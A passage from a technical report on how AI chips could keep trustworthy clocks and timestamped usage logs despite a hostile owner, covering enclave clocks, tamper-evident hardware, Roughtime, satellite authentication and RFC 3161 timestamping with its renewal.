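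All three enclaves ran on the same computer, and the longest experiment lasted eight hours. The attacks exploit Triad's rules rather than a quirk of that computer, so they would probably work elsewhere. Even without an attack, the clocks typically drifted by about 110 ppm, which is over nine seconds a day. Bettinger and colleagues attribute this drift to the short calibration. The usual network time protocol, NTP, allows a drift of only 15 ppm and measures clocks over periods ranging from 16 seconds to 36 hours.

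In December 2025, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues published *TriHaRd*, a replacement for Triad. It replaces the one-second measurement with one lasting about 100 seconds, followed by small corrections. Enclaves compare their clocks but never adjust them to match one another, so the error in a fast clock can't spread. An enclave also rechecks its time after a set period, even if nothing has interrupted it. Before it can issue timestamps, its clock must agree with the time server and with enough of the other enclaves. According to the paper, TriHaRd withstands the known attacks on Triad and keeps clock drift within 15 ppm.

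TriHaRd's guarantee holds only if the attacker controls fewer than half the machines. That may be reasonable for a group of independent operators, but the owner of an AI data centre controls every machine in it. If the owner delayed the time server's messages to all of them equally, their clocks could fall behind together and still agree. For the guarantee to hold, some of the machines would have to belong to other organisations. TriHaRd also assumes that the attacker wants the time service to stay available, but an owner who is backdating a run may be willing to go without a clock for three weeks.

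Intel and AMD protect the clock better when the sealed-off part is a whole virtual machine rather than a small enclave. Intel's TDX detects any change the host makes to the counter and raises an error. AMD's Secure TSC gives each virtual machine a counter that rises steadily whatever the host does to its own. Bettinger and colleagues still prefer small enclaves, because a virtual machine contains a complete operating system and is harder to check for flaws. For a usage log, both features would block some of the easiest attacks by a level 1 owner. But they protect only the measurement of elapsed time in a running virtual machine, and they do not supply a date or cover time when the computer is off.

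ARM's TrustZone, which is common in phones, reserves a counter and a timer for a secure area that the ordinary operating system cannot reach. The clock is then as safe as the software in that area. Nasrullah and Anwar count 22 known vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2023 in such software for Nvidia's Tegra processors, 17 of them critical.

### Making the clock harder to manipulate

An AI chip probably has several hardware clocks, and Petrie suggests comparing them to detect tampering. The chip would count the cycles of one clock during a fixed number of cycles of another, and raise an alarm if the ratio changed. Bettinger and colleagues' work on Triad shows how sensitive such a check can be. They counted how many simple instructions a processor core ran in 15 million ticks of a counter, or about five milliseconds. In 10,000 runs at a fixed core speed, the average was about 632,000 instructions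 and, leaving out two outliers, the standard deviation was 2.9, or about 5 ppm of the average.

Comparing a chip's clocks can reveal tampering only if they have independent oscillators. Chips often derive several internal frequencies from one crystal, and slowing that crystal would slow them all in proportion. An on-chip oscillator would be independent of the crystal, but its rate can vary by 1% without any tampering. An alarm would have to tolerate that variation, so an owner could slow the crystal by almost 1% unnoticed. The clock would then fall about 14 minutes behind each day, which might be enough for a run just after midnight on 1 June to be recorded as 31 May. Comparing clocks also cannot detect a power cut that stops every oscillator at once.

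Chips usually compare clocks in order to correct them. STMicroelectronics's recalibration service treats a clock derived from an external oscillator as always accurate and adjusts the on-chip oscillators to match it. An owner who replaced the external oscillator with an inaccurate one would therefore make the on-chip oscillators inaccurate too. A chip designed for usage records would instead have to treat a disagreement between its clocks as a sign of tampering and leave them unadjusted.

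Temperature compensation reduces the clock error caused by heating and cooling, and O'Gara and colleagues would apply it to a counter that can only increase. An owner might try to make the thermometer give a false reading, for example by warming it while the crystal stays cool. But if the designers limit the correction to 100 ppm, a false reading can add at most about nine seconds of error a day.

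A tamper-detecting enclosure can guard against the owner replacing the clock's crystal. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes adding a secure processor to each AI chip to check that the chip's work complies with agreed rules. The processor's inputs would include a real-time clock, which keeps the actual date and time, and the tamper detection would cover that clock. If the sensors detected an intrusion, they would permanently disable the chip.

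*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a longer technical report on the same proposal, reviews the state of such enclosures. Only four devices on sale had the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device, and it was unclear how well they would resist an attack by a state. Petrie and Aarne argue that for checking past use, the enclosure only has to show evidence of tampering. Such an enclosure should be faster to develop than one that destroys the chip when someone tampers with it, but somebody would have to inspect the chips.

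A clock uses very little power, so it would be much easier to seal than a whole AI chip. But if the clock were sealed separately, its readings would have to travel to the chip, and the owner could delay them on the way, as with T3E. Putting both in one enclosure avoids this problem but brings back the difficulty of cooling the chip. Either way, the owner controls the temperature outside and the power coming in.

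A battery would keep the clock running when the owner cuts the power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest placing one inside the enclosure to cover reboots, shipping and storage. They also consider a larger, replaceable battery outside it. If someone removed the outer battery, the inner one would power the clock long enough for ordinary maintenance and then trigger the tamper response. The flexHEG memo considers a circuit that needs power to keep a small incendiary charge from igniting, so that losing all power would destroy the chip.

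Destroying a chip because its battery has run down seems excessive for record keeping. Under a less drastic rule, the chip would mark its time as unknown after any loss of power and date no entries until it had checked the time with an outside party. TPM software already does part of this. Arm (2025) notes in its TPM code that when the clock resets at power-on, the TPM also records that the clock had stopped. An owner would then gain nothing by draining the battery, which would be there only for convenience.

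Some experimental timers run without power. A Fowler–Nordheim timer, named after the quantum effect it uses, stores electric charge behind a thin insulating layer. Electrons slowly leak through the layer whether or not the chip is on, so the chip can estimate how long it was off by measuring the remaining charge at startup. The leak slows as the charge drains, which makes the estimate less precise over long periods. Even a timer accurate only to 10% could show that a shutdown had lasted between 19 and 23 days, which would expose the owner in the permit example. A practical version would also have to withstand heating and attempts by the owner to restore the charge.

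### Counting cycles instead of time

Proposals for AI chips differ on whether to include a clock. O'Gara and colleagues want a real-time clock so that operating licences can expire on a fixed date. Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among their 25 design goals, to support rules that depend on time.

Petrie's earlier design has the chip count clock cycles instead of using dates. The regulator gives each chip a licence for a certain number of cycles, and the chip stops when it has used them up. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 7.7 days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they are the closest measure of how long a chip has been in use. Petrie needed no more detail because the aim was only to switch chips on or off.

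Cycle counting removes much of the incentive to tamper. If the meter counts the same cycles that drive the arithmetic, an owner who slows the cycles also slows the work. A chip that is off uses none of its allowance, but it does no work. However, owners can save up licences for later because the licences have no expiry date. Petrie proposes that, before issuing new licences, the regulator demand signed proof that the chip has used its old ones.

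Cycle counts can limit the total amount of computing, but a rule that starts on a certain date also needs a clock or outside evidence of the date.

### Fresh challenges and isolated chips

The chip could also request authorisation from the regulator whenever it starts up. Petrie suggests this for chips that have no secure memory for recording which licences they have used. The chip generates a request containing random data as a nonce, and the owner forwards it to the regulator, which signs it. The chip checks the signature and allows a set number of operations before another signed request is needed.

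If the regulator added the date to its answer, the chip would also have a starting time for its clock. This is safer than relying on a clock to stay right for the chip's whole life, because one successful attack on such a clock leaves it wrong until somebody checks it. With a challenge at every start, switching the chip off for three weeks no longer helps the owner, since the first answer afterwards includes the current date. The method requires a good random number generator, because an owner who could make the chip repeat an old challenge could also replay the old answer.

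The chip would still need a clock between challenges, but it need not be very accurate. If the chip sent the regulator a challenge once a day, even an on-chip oscillator with a drift of 1% would be at most 14.4 minutes out, plus any error from delays in delivering the answer. After 30 days without contact, that oscillator could be 7.2 hours out, while a 20 ppm crystal could be 52 seconds out. These figures assume that the drift bound holds. An owner who can interfere with the oscillator could cause larger errors, but they would build up only until the next challenge.

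Companies and governments may keep their most sensitive computers air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, so the chips in them cannot contact the regulator directly. Petrie proposes that the owners collect the chips' identity numbers and apply for licences by email or through a website. This works for a licence that the regulator can prepare in advance, but a fresh challenge has to start with the chip. Somebody would have to carry the chip's random data out and the regulator's answer back in, and repeat this after every restart.

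If a chip waited two days for the regulator's answer to its request, the regulator could have signed that answer at any point in those two days, so the chip's clock could start up to two days behind. The owner could also delay the answer on purpose. The chip could limit this by rejecting answers that took too long, but it would have to measure the delay with its own clock. If the owner never delivered an answer, a chip that required a licence would stop working, while one that only kept a log could continue adding entries but could not date them.

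## How can a chip learn the time over a network its owner controls?

A chip whose clock has stopped can request the date from a time server, but the request and the response travel over the owner's network. If the server signs its response, the owner cannot change it but can still hold it back. Suppose a server signs the message "14:00 on 20 May" and the owner delivers it on 10 June. The signature is still valid, and a chip that set its clock by the message would be three weeks behind.

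A chip's owner can delay the time messages sent to it, even if they are encrypted. *Encryption is Futile* (2018) describes delay as a fundamental limit on setting clocks over an untrusted network, whatever the protocol. The paper is about high-precision systems such as mobile phone networks, where even a tiny delay can do damage because clocks must agree to within a microsecond. A usage log can tolerate an error of several seconds, so the chip needs to determine the longest time a message could have been delayed, but it doesn't need to detect every delay.

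### Why a round trip is safer than a broadcast

Some time services, such as navigation satellites, broadcast the time to receivers that don't reply. Narula and Humphreys (2017), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, prove that no one-way service can be secure against delay. Suppose a broadcast gives the time as 12:00:00 and arrives when the chip's clock shows 12:00:05. Ignoring normal travel time, either the clock is five seconds fast or somebody held the message for five seconds. The message is the same in both cases, so the chip cannot tell which is true.

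If the receiver's clock is behind by Δt and an attacker adds a delay of τ, the receiver will estimate that its clock is behind by roughly Δt − τ. The receiver cannot solve for both unknowns from this one measurement, and cryptography does not supply a second.

A chip can learn the time over a network its owner controls by sending a time server a request containing a fresh nonce and measuring how long the signed reply takes to arrive. The server cannot have signed the reply before the chip sent the request, because nobody knew the nonce until then.

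Suppose the reply gives a time M and a radius R, which means that the true time was between M − R and M + R when the server signed. Call the true time of signing S, the true time of arrival T, and the number of seconds between request and reply e. Then:

- M − R ≤ S ≤ M + R, if the server is honest and its clock is as accurate as it claims.
- S ≤ T ≤ S + e, because the server signed at some point during the round trip.
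- Therefore M − R ≤ T ≤ M + R + e.

If a reply is timestamped 14:00:00 with a radius of three seconds and arrives two seconds after the request, the time on arrival is between 13:59:57 and 14:00:05.

IETF's *Roughtime* (2023), a draft protocol built on this idea, notes that an attacker who delays messages can only lengthen the interval between request and reply, or stop the exchange. A longer interval raises the upper limit on the time but doesn't change the lower one. If the owner adds a minute of delay, the range becomes a minute wider but still contains the true time.

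A chip that sets its clock to M, ignoring the rest of the range, can end up as much as R + e behind but no more than R ahead, so delay helps an owner backdate entries but not forward-date them. The chip can avoid this by recording the whole range in its log. It also needs a timeout, so that it rejects any reply for which e exceeds a set limit. Otherwise the range could become too wide to be useful.

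Measuring the round trip is not always enough. The Precision Time Protocol, a standard for very accurate clocks, measures it and then assumes that the message took equally long in each direction. An attacker who delays only one direction by 10 milliseconds can therefore shift the clock by 5 milliseconds. Narula and Humphreys set out three conditions that a two-way protocol must meet to detect any error larger than a chosen limit L:

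1. **Unpredictable messages.** Neither side's messages can be predictable. Otherwise an attacker could send a copy of one message early and delay the other by the same amount, which would leave the round trip looking normal.
2. **No shortcut.** Nobody can have a route that is faster than the normal one by more than L, since that would allow the same trick.
3. **A known round trip.** The party timing the exchange must know how long it normally takes, and be able to measure it, to within L.

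The protocol is provably secure under somewhat stricter versions of these conditions. An attacker who cannot forge a message or send one faster than light can only add delay. A delay long enough to cause a clock error of L also lengthens the round trip by about L, which triggers an alarm whose threshold is slightly below L.

The range from M − R to M + R + e depends only on the messages being unpredictable. It treats the entire round trip as possible error, so it does not matter how long the trip normally takes or whether somebody has a faster route. The range is precise enough for a usage log, though it would be far too imprecise for a power grid.

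However, the nonce must be unpredictable. An owner who could guess it could save a signed reply from 20 May and deliver it within milliseconds of the chip's request on 10 June, so the round-trip time would not show that the reply was old.

### Slowing the clock that times the reply

The chip has to measure the wait, e, with its own clock, which the owner may be able to slow. If the clock drifts by at most a fraction ρ and counts c seconds, the true wait was at most c ÷ (1 − ρ). With an on-chip oscillator that drifts by up to 1%, a 10-second timeout could last 10.1 seconds, which is harmless. If the owner slows the clock to half speed, the same timeout lasts 20 seconds.

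To make the chip accept a reply from 21 days ago, the owner would have to slow the clock by a factor of more than 181,000, which in practice means stopping it. Cutting the power would not work if the chip kept its nonce only in memory that loses its contents without power. After restarting, the chip would have no record of the request and would reject the reply.

An owner who has replaced a chip's external crystal might be able to stop its ticks while the power stays on. If the timeout depended only on those ticks, the chip would still have the nonce three weeks later and would measure no delay. Comparing the chip's clocks, as Petrie suggests, would reveal the stoppage, since even an inaccurate on-chip oscillator can distinguish ten seconds from three weeks.

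Alternatively, the party with the reliable clock can time the exchange, as in remote attestation with nonces and in Narula and Humphreys' model. A verifier's server could send the chip a nonce at 12:00:00 and get back a signed reply at 12:00:02, in which the chip's clock shows 11:45:00. This would show that the clock was between 15 minutes and 15 minutes 2 seconds behind when the chip signed, no matter how fast it was ticking. The server could sign that finding for the chip's log.

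### How Roughtime works

*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a protocol designed to give an approximate time to devices that may start with no information about the time, and to let them prove that a server has given a wrong time. A device needs only a list of servers and each server's long-term public key. These keys ideally never change, so a device can still check a reply after years in storage.

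One exchange works as follows:

1. The chip sends a request containing a random 32-byte nonce. It normally pads the request to at least 1,024 bytes. Servers may not send a reply larger than the request, so attackers cannot use them to multiply junk traffic.
2. The server hashes the requests it has received into a Merkle tree and signs the root. One signature can therefore serve many clients.
3. The signed part of the reply contains the root, the midpoint M in whole seconds and the radius R. The radius cannot be zero. Servers with no information about leap seconds should use at least three seconds.
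4. The reply includes the hashes that link the chip's request to the root. It also includes a certificate, signed with the server's long-term key, which authorises a temporary key to sign times between two dates. This delegation means that the long-term key does not have to be on a machine connected to the internet.
5. The chip checks both signatures, recomputes the root from its own request, and confirms that M falls between the two dates on the certificate.

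Servers should also send some deliberately faulty replies, including ones that combine a wrong time with an invalid signature. Clients that skip the checks will then get the wrong time, which may prompt someone to fix those clients.

A dishonest server can pass all these checks, so the chip must query at least three servers, picked at random from its list, one after another. The list must include at least three working servers run by different parties. Each nonce after the first is a hash of the previous server's entire reply combined with a new random value. The chip could not have made any later request without the previous reply, so the chain proves the order of the replies.

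The chip then compares every pair. If reply i came before reply j, it requires

M_i − R_i ≤ M_j + R_j.

The earliest possible time of the first reply must not be later than the latest possible time of the second. Suppose it is noon and three servers, A, B and C, each use a radius of three seconds. If B's clock is ten minutes slow, B replies 11:50 after A has replied 12:00. The check fails, because a delay between the replies could only make B's time later.

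If A is the slow one, the replies are 11:50, 12:00 and 12:00. These times are consistent, because ten minutes could have passed between A's reply and B's. The chip therefore has to query all the servers again in the same order. A then replies 11:50 after C has replied 12:00, and both times can't be correct. The second round also reveals the error if C's clock is fast.

A failed check proves that at least one server gave a wrong time, but not which one. The client can put the requests, replies and random values into a malfeasance report, from which anyone can recompute the chain. Ladd and Dansarie leave others to decide what to do with a report, but suggest that an online forum where people judge each case could be enough.

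The checks do not detect servers that all give the same wrong time. The owner can also partly influence which servers the chip uses, since the chip may try another server if one is blocked. For usage records, the verifier would have to choose the list of servers, and it would be safer for the chip to require replies from particular servers than to accept replies from any three.

### Dating the log with a Roughtime reply

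A Roughtime exchange can also date the log itself. The chip uses a hash of its log head and a random value as the nonce, instead of a purely random value. The server's signature then depends on the log head, so the log head must have existed when the server signed, which was no later than M + R.

In the invented log, the chip finished entry 5,220 shortly before 23:02 on 20 May. Suppose it then sends a nonce made from that log head and gets a reply giving the time as 23:02:10, with a radius of three seconds. Entry 5,220 and everything before it must have existed by 23:02:13. If the chip copies the reply into entry 5,221, that entry and all later ones must have been written after 23:02:07, because the server's signature, like a pulse, could not have been known before it was issued.

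To check this months later, the verifier needs the log head, the random value, the request and the reply. It hashes the log head and random value to get the nonce, finds the nonce in the request, and follows the hashes from the request to the signed root.

The latest bound does not depend on the chip's clock or on how quickly the reply arrives. If the owner delays the request, the server signs a later time, which makes the record look newer. Delaying the reply does not change the signed time.

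This also makes Roughtime more useful for air-gapped chips. Even if a courier takes two days to carry a request out and the reply back, the reply shows to within a few seconds when the server signed the log head, and that the log head existed by then. The server could sign it soon after the courier leaves the building.

With three servers, the verifier does not have to know which one to trust. Every nonce in the chain depends on the reply before it, and therefore on the log head. If at least one server was honest, the verifier can safely use the largest M + R among the replies as the latest time the log head could have been created.

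Dansarie's *New Roughtime IETF draft* reported that an earlier version of the specification added advice on making nonces from a user's own data. The current version warns that nonrandom nonces can leak private data or let somebody track a device. Hashing the data with a random value prevents this, because an outsider cannot tell the resulting hash from a random number.

The chip also needs the random value if it sets its clock from the same exchange. If the nonce were a hash of the log head alone, the owner could switch the chip off on 20 May, send the request on its behalf, and save the reply. When the owner switched the chip on again on 10 June, its log head would be unchanged, so it would send the same nonce and the owner could immediately return the saved reply.

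The replies take up little space. Querying three servers twice with 1,024-byte requests produces at most about 12 kilobytes. Doing this every hour would add about 108 megabytes a year. Chips whose log heads share a Merkle tree could share the replies.

### What Roughtime does not guarantee

Ladd and Dansarie state that a valid reply proves only that the server vouched for the time in it, not that the time is correct. Their specification does not cover how to maintain the list of trusted servers or judge violations, although they call both essential for security.

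Somebody could also steal a server's temporary key and, even after its certificate expires, sign replies stating any time between the certificate's start and end dates. This matters more for a log than for a clock. For example, an owner who obtained a key that was valid in May could create a log head on 10 June and use the key to sign a reply dating it to 20 May.

The specification's remedy is to query several servers. If a verifier required replies from three, the genuine replies would contradict the false date unless the owner had stolen keys from all three. Servers could also reduce the risk by destroying each temporary key when its certificate expires. A stolen long-term key would be worse, since the thief could issue new certificates for any dates.

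Roughtime uses only one type of signature, Ed25519, which a large quantum computer could break. Ladd and Dansarie say that a new version of Roughtime will have to replace the current one before such computers arrive. The new version would protect chips that request the time after the switch, but not replies already stored in logs. Someone with a quantum computer could forge a reply dated 2026, so the old replies would lose their value as evidence unless other parties had already recorded them.

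### Roughtime's status and public servers

The IESG, the committee that approves IETF standards, approved Roughtime as an Experimental RFC, a category for protocols that need more practical testing. Its announcement, forwarded by McDonald (2026) in *Document Action*, was dated 17 March 2026. IANA's *Roughtime* (2026), the official register of the protocol's codes, gave no RFC number when it was created ten days later. TimeNL, a time service from the Dutch research group SIDN Labs, now refers to the protocol as RFC 10049, so the IETF has evidently published it.

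McDonald wrote that Roughtime was already in wide use inside cloud companies and content delivery networks. Few servers are open to the public, however. In *Up-to-date list of Roughtime servers?*, April (2025) asked for a list other than Cloudflare's, and another user, Alex Marti, replied with seven servers under five domain names. Marti estimated that they followed three different drafts of the protocol. The list gives the same public key for two servers with different names. This is probably a mistake, and it matters because Roughtime identifies servers by their keys.

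Marti thought that another server, roughtime.se, had gone offline. Dansarie, who runs it, replied in January 2026 that it had never stopped, but that it ignored requests in older formats and was unreachable through one large network operator. TimeNL also runs a server, which brings the total to nine. The nine are not fully independent, because Dansarie works for Netnod, which operates two of the other servers.

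None of these services seems ready for a treaty to depend on. TimeNL tells people to use its server at their own risk and to add at least two others. Cloudflare describes its service as a beta and warns that its long-term key may change. If it does, a chip with the old key built in at the factory will reject every reply from Cloudflare. Regulators or treaty partners would probably have to run their own servers and promise not to change their long-term keys.

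### Network Time Security

Most computers get the time through the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which dates from 1985 and is usually accurate to a few milliseconds. Network Time Security (NTS) adds authentication to NTP. ServerNews' *Дата, время, подпись*, a Russian trade news report about Meta moving its public time service to NTS, describes how this works. The client and server first agree on secret keys over TLS, the protocol that secures websites, and then use the keys to authenticate each time message.

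| Method | Two-way? | What must the chip already know about the time? | What can a later verifier check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTS | Yes | Enough to check a certificate | Nothing signed by the server |
| Roughtime | Yes | Nothing | The server's signed reply |
| Galileo OSNMA | No | The time to within about 30 seconds | An earliest bound only |

A chip uses NTS to learn the time, but it must already know the date to check the NTS server's certificate. A chip whose clock is three weeks slow might reject a new certificate as not yet valid. It might also accept an expired one, which would help an owner who had stolen the matching key. According to ServerNews, the maximum lifetime of these certificates will fall to 47 days by March 2029, so even a modest clock error will cause these mistakes more often.

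Ladd and Dansarie suggest first getting a rough time from Roughtime and using it to check the certificate. The chip can then use NTP to get a more precise time, rejecting any measurement outside the range Roughtime established. The chip widens this range over time to allow for drift in its own clock.

NTS is less useful for the log. IETF's *Roughtime* (2022), an earlier draft, finds that NTS identifies the server but provides no evidence if the server misbehaves. The client and server share the same secret keys, so either could have produced any message between them, and a reply saved in the log doesn't prove to a third party that the server sent it. An owner who extracted the keys from the chip could write replies with any date.

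### Satellite time

Navigation satellites carry atomic clocks and can set a receiver's clock to within tens of nanoseconds. Many time servers rely on them, including two of TimeNL's NTS servers, which use satellite signals as their main reference. But time server operators control their own antennas, while an AI chip would rely on an antenna controlled by the chip's owner.

Galileo, the EU's navigation system, authenticates its broadcasts with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The satellites use a secret key to compute a short code, which they attach to their data, and publish the key about 30 seconds later so that receivers can check the code. Each new key hashes to the previous one, so receivers can confirm that it is genuine, but nobody can work out the next key.

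This works only if the receiver is sure that the data arrived before the key became public. Once the key is public, anyone can use it to forge data for the same moment. The chip therefore needs a clock that is already correct to within about 30 seconds. If the clock is three weeks behind on 10 June, the owner could deceive the chip without forging anything, by playing it a recording of the signals from 20 May. The codes and keys would arrive in the right order and at the times the chip expects.

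Narula and Humphreys review several ways to detect a false or delayed radio signal. A receiver can watch for an unusual increase in signal strength, but an attacker can cancel out the real signal with an inverted copy, as researchers have demonstrated in a laboratory. The receiver can also check the direction the signal comes from, but the attacker can stand between the receiver and the transmitter. Several receivers can compare their results, but the attacker can deceive all of them at once. A data centre's owner can more easily unplug the antenna and connect a recorder to the same cable.

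The owner could still mislead a chip that has the right time by delaying the satellite signals by a fraction of a second, letting the chip adjust its clock, and then delaying them a little more. The chip can limit the damage by refusing corrections larger than the most its own clock could have drifted, but the satellites would then protect against backdating no better than the clock alone.

Satellite Time and Location (STL) is a commercial service broadcast from Iridium's low-orbit satellites. Its signals are much stronger than Galileo's and can often reach indoors, so the machine might not need a rooftop antenna and a cable that the owner can tamper with. But the broadcasts are still one-way, so the owner could put the machine in a room that blocks radio waves and play it delayed signals.

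An authenticated broadcast can be delayed but not received before it is sent. A genuine OSNMA key from 14:00 on 20 May therefore shows that the current time is 14:00 on 20 May or later, though, like a beacon pulse, it doesn't show how much later. This would stop an owner from using satellite signals to run a chip's clock ahead and create idle entries for all of July on 1 July.

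## How does a timestamping authority prove that a record already existed?

Satellite signals and beacon pulses can show that an entry was made after a certain time, but ruling out backdating requires proof that it existed by a certain time. A Roughtime server can supply that proof, but its main purpose is to set clocks. Timestamping authorities (TSAs) are designed to supply it. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (RFC 3161; Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines the standard format for requests to a TSA and the tokens it returns.

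### Requesting a token

In the invented log, the owner got a timestamp token at 23:02 on 20 May for the log head, which was the hash of entry 5,220. The request would contain:

- the log head and the name of the hash algorithm, SHA-256
- a nonce
- the policy the owner wants, meaning the published rules under which the authority issues the token
- a yes or no for whether the reply should include the authority's certificate

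Only the first item and a version number are required. An owner who expects a dispute should also ask for the certificate, because the verifier will need it later.

The owner keeps the log and sends the authority only a hash of it, so the authority never learns how much work the chip did and can delete the request after signing. Haber and Stornetta first considered a service that would keep a dated copy of every document, but such a service could read everything its customers sent and would need ever more storage.

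Adams and colleagues also forbid the authority from naming the requester in the token or examining the hash beyond checking its length. The authority would still know when each request arrived and probably which network address it came from. To hide the activity of individual chips, an owner could request one token for the root of a Merkle tree covering the whole data centre's records.

Since the authority sees only a hash, it will stamp a false log as readily as a true one.

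The owner can send the request over the web or by email, or save it as a file for a courier to carry out of an air-gapped site. As with Roughtime, a delay in returning the token does not change the time recorded in it.

### What the authority signs

The main fields of the token for entry 5,220 might look like this:

| Field | Invented example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The code for the authority's standard policy | The rules under which the authority issued the token |
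| Message imprint | SHA-256 and the log head | The hash from the request |
| Serial number | 884213 | A number that the authority never uses twice |
| Generation time | 20 May, 23:02:00 UTC | When the authority created the token |
| Accuracy | 1 second | How far the generation time may be from true time |
| Ordering | False | Whether the times alone put this authority's tokens in order |
| Nonce | 5081776203914472318 | The random number from the request |

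The authority signs all the fields together with a key it uses only for timestamps. The key's certificate must state this restriction, so someone who steals the key for the authority's website cannot use it to make valid tokens.

When the reply arrives, the requester checks the signature and confirms that the hash, the algorithm and the nonce match the request. Months later, the verifier does a longer series of checks:

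1. Recompute the hash chain up to entry 5,220 and confirm that the result is the hash in the token.
2. Check the authority's signature, and check that its certificate allows timestamping.
3. Find out whether the authority has revoked that certificate and, if so, when and why.
4. Decide whether the policy is acceptable.
5. Add the accuracy to the generation time to get the latest bound, which here is 23:02:01.

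Tokens also limit the damage if someone steals the chip's signing key. Adams and colleagues describe how a token can show that a signature existed before the signer's certificate was revoked. If a thief steals a chip's key on 5 June, the verifier can keep the entries with tokens from before that date and reject the rest, instead of discarding the whole log. This works only if the verifier knows roughly when the theft happened, and an owner who extracted the key would not reveal the date.

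### What the accuracy and ordering fields promise

The accuracy field gives a range for when the authority created the token, which may be much later than when the chip wrote the entry. The figure is the authority's own claim about its clock. RFC 3161 allows an authority to omit the field and state its accuracy elsewhere, such as in its policy.

The ordering field affects how a verifier can compare tokens. Suppose one chip's token has a generation time of 23:02:00.0 and another's has 23:02:01.5, each with an accuracy of one second. If the ordering field is false, the verifier can tell which token came first only if the times differ by more than the sum of the accuracies, which is two seconds here. These times differ by 1.5 seconds, so either token could be the earlier one. If the field is true, the authority promises that the times always put its own tokens in the right order.

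That guarantee does not cover tokens from other authorities or the order in which the chips wrote the records. Within a single log, the hash chain already fixes the order of entries, so the field is mainly useful for comparing records from different chips.

### How a token loses its value

A dispute over a chip's log might arise years after the usage it records. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), an IETF standard for preserving timestamps, notes that some organisations must archive signed data for 30 years or more. In that time, certificates expire, keys leak and algorithms weaken.

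If the authority revokes a key's certificate and gives an innocent reason, such as closing down, the tokens signed with that key before the revocation stay valid. If it gives no reason, Adams and colleagues require verifiers to treat every token from that key as invalid. A clerical omission could therefore invalidate the timestamps on thousands of accurate logs.

A stolen key is worse, because the thief can sign tokens with any past date. Nobody can then trust a token from that key on its signature alone, even if it was issued years before the theft. The authority's records of the tokens it issued, or a second token from another authority, may help to separate genuine tokens from forgeries. Without such evidence, honest owners could lose proof of their earlier dates. If a strict rule dates any entry without a valid token to when the verifier received it, a run timestamped in May but received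 in June could count as June work.

Hash functions also fail. In 2001, Adams and colleagues used SHA-1 and MD5 as examples for the hash field, and attackers can now produce collisions (two inputs with the same hash) for both. Haber and Stornetta point out that this is more serious for timestamps than for payments. Completed transfers still stand if someone breaks the function protecting a payment system, but a broken hash function casts doubt on every timestamp that relied on it.

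### Renewing a token before it fails

A token can remain reliable after its signature method is broken if the owner has it timestamped again beforehand. Suppose the token for entry 5,220 dates from May 2026. In 2030 the owner has it stamped again by an authority that uses a stronger signature, and in 2035 somebody breaks the older signature method. An attacker can now forge tokens dated 2026, but cannot show that they existed in 2030. The 2030 stamp shows that the original token existed before anyone could forge it, so a verifier can still rely on its original date.

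Gondrom and colleagues distinguish two procedures:

- **Timestamp renewal** hashes the old token and gets a new token for that hash. It is enough when a certificate is about to expire or a signature algorithm is weakening, and it does not require access to the log.
- **Hash-tree renewal** is necessary when the hash function that protects the data is weakening. Somebody hashes the original data again with a new function H, combines the result with a hash of all the earlier tokens, and gets a token for

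  H( H(log) + H(earlier tokens) ),

  where the plus sign means joining the two hashes end to end.

Renewing a timestamp requires hashing the log itself with the new hash function and stamping that hash together with the old token, which ties the token to one version of the log. If somebody can find a second log with the same SHA-256 hash as the first, the old token fits both, so renewing only the token would preserve it for the forgery too. Haber and Stornetta originally thought that stamping the old token alone would always be enough, but Bayer and colleagues corrected this.

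For a chip's log, hash-tree renewal has to cover every entry and not just the log head, because the links between entries rely on the same weakening hash function. A verifier who keeps copies of the tokens can renew the timestamps without help, but hash-tree renewal requires the complete log, and the owner may be the only one who has it. The rules would have to make renewal the owner's duty, or an owner could let inconvenient evidence lapse. Software already exists for both procedures, such as the cryptography library documented in Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*.

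To verify a renewed record, the verifier checks its timestamp tokens in order. Each token must have been valid when the next one was issued, and the newest must be valid today. Whoever renews the record must also save the certificates and revocation lists, because the authority that issued them may no longer exist.

A timestamp must be renewed before the algorithms behind it are broken, because a later renewal cannot restore the proof. That deadline is hard to know, since an attacker may break an algorithm long before the public finds out. Gondrom and colleagues therefore recommend keeping at least two separate evidence records, with different hash functions, authorities and signature algorithms. Using two authorities with the same signature algorithm protects against the theft of one key, but not against a flaw in the algorithm.

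The quantum computers that threaten stored Roughtime replies could also break the signature methods that timestamping authorities commonly use, for all of them at once. Hash functions would hold up much better, so renewing a timestamp should be enough to protect it, provided that the new token has a post-quantum signature and the owner gets it before such a computer exists. Owners have reason to renew early because a state might keep its first such computer secret.

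Not all timestamping authorities are ready for post-quantum signatures. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, announced in June 2025 that it would adopt post-quantum algorithms in its services, including its timestamping authority, once reliable and vetted versions were available in the programming language it uses. It has since warned that the transition will break existing client programs. Chips could avoid most of the disruption, because a chip that only needs its log head stamped can leave checking the signature to the owner and the verifier. A chip that sets its clock by a server's reply still has to check the signature itself.

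### When the authority itself backdates

This proof assumes that the authority signs the true time. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge that neither hashes nor signatures stop an authority from issuing a false timestamp. An owner could bribe the authority, or a state could order one in its territory to cooperate. On 10 June, the authority could then sign a new log head with the time 23:02 on 20 May, and the token would pass every check in RFC 3161. Its serial number would not reveal the backdating, because it only has to be unique. A trusted signer may cheat, as WoSign did when it backdated certificates.

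Their first solution makes each timestamp depend on the ones before it. When the authority receives the nth request, it signs a certificate

C_n = (n, t_n, ID_n, y_n, L_n),

where t_n is the time, ID_n identifies the customer and y_n is the customer's hash. L_n is the link to the previous certificate:

L_n = (t_{n−1}, ID_{n−1}, y_{n−1}, H(L_{n−1})).

The links form a hash chain, so each certificate depends on all the earlier ones. After handling the next request, the authority also tells customer n who customer n + 1 is.

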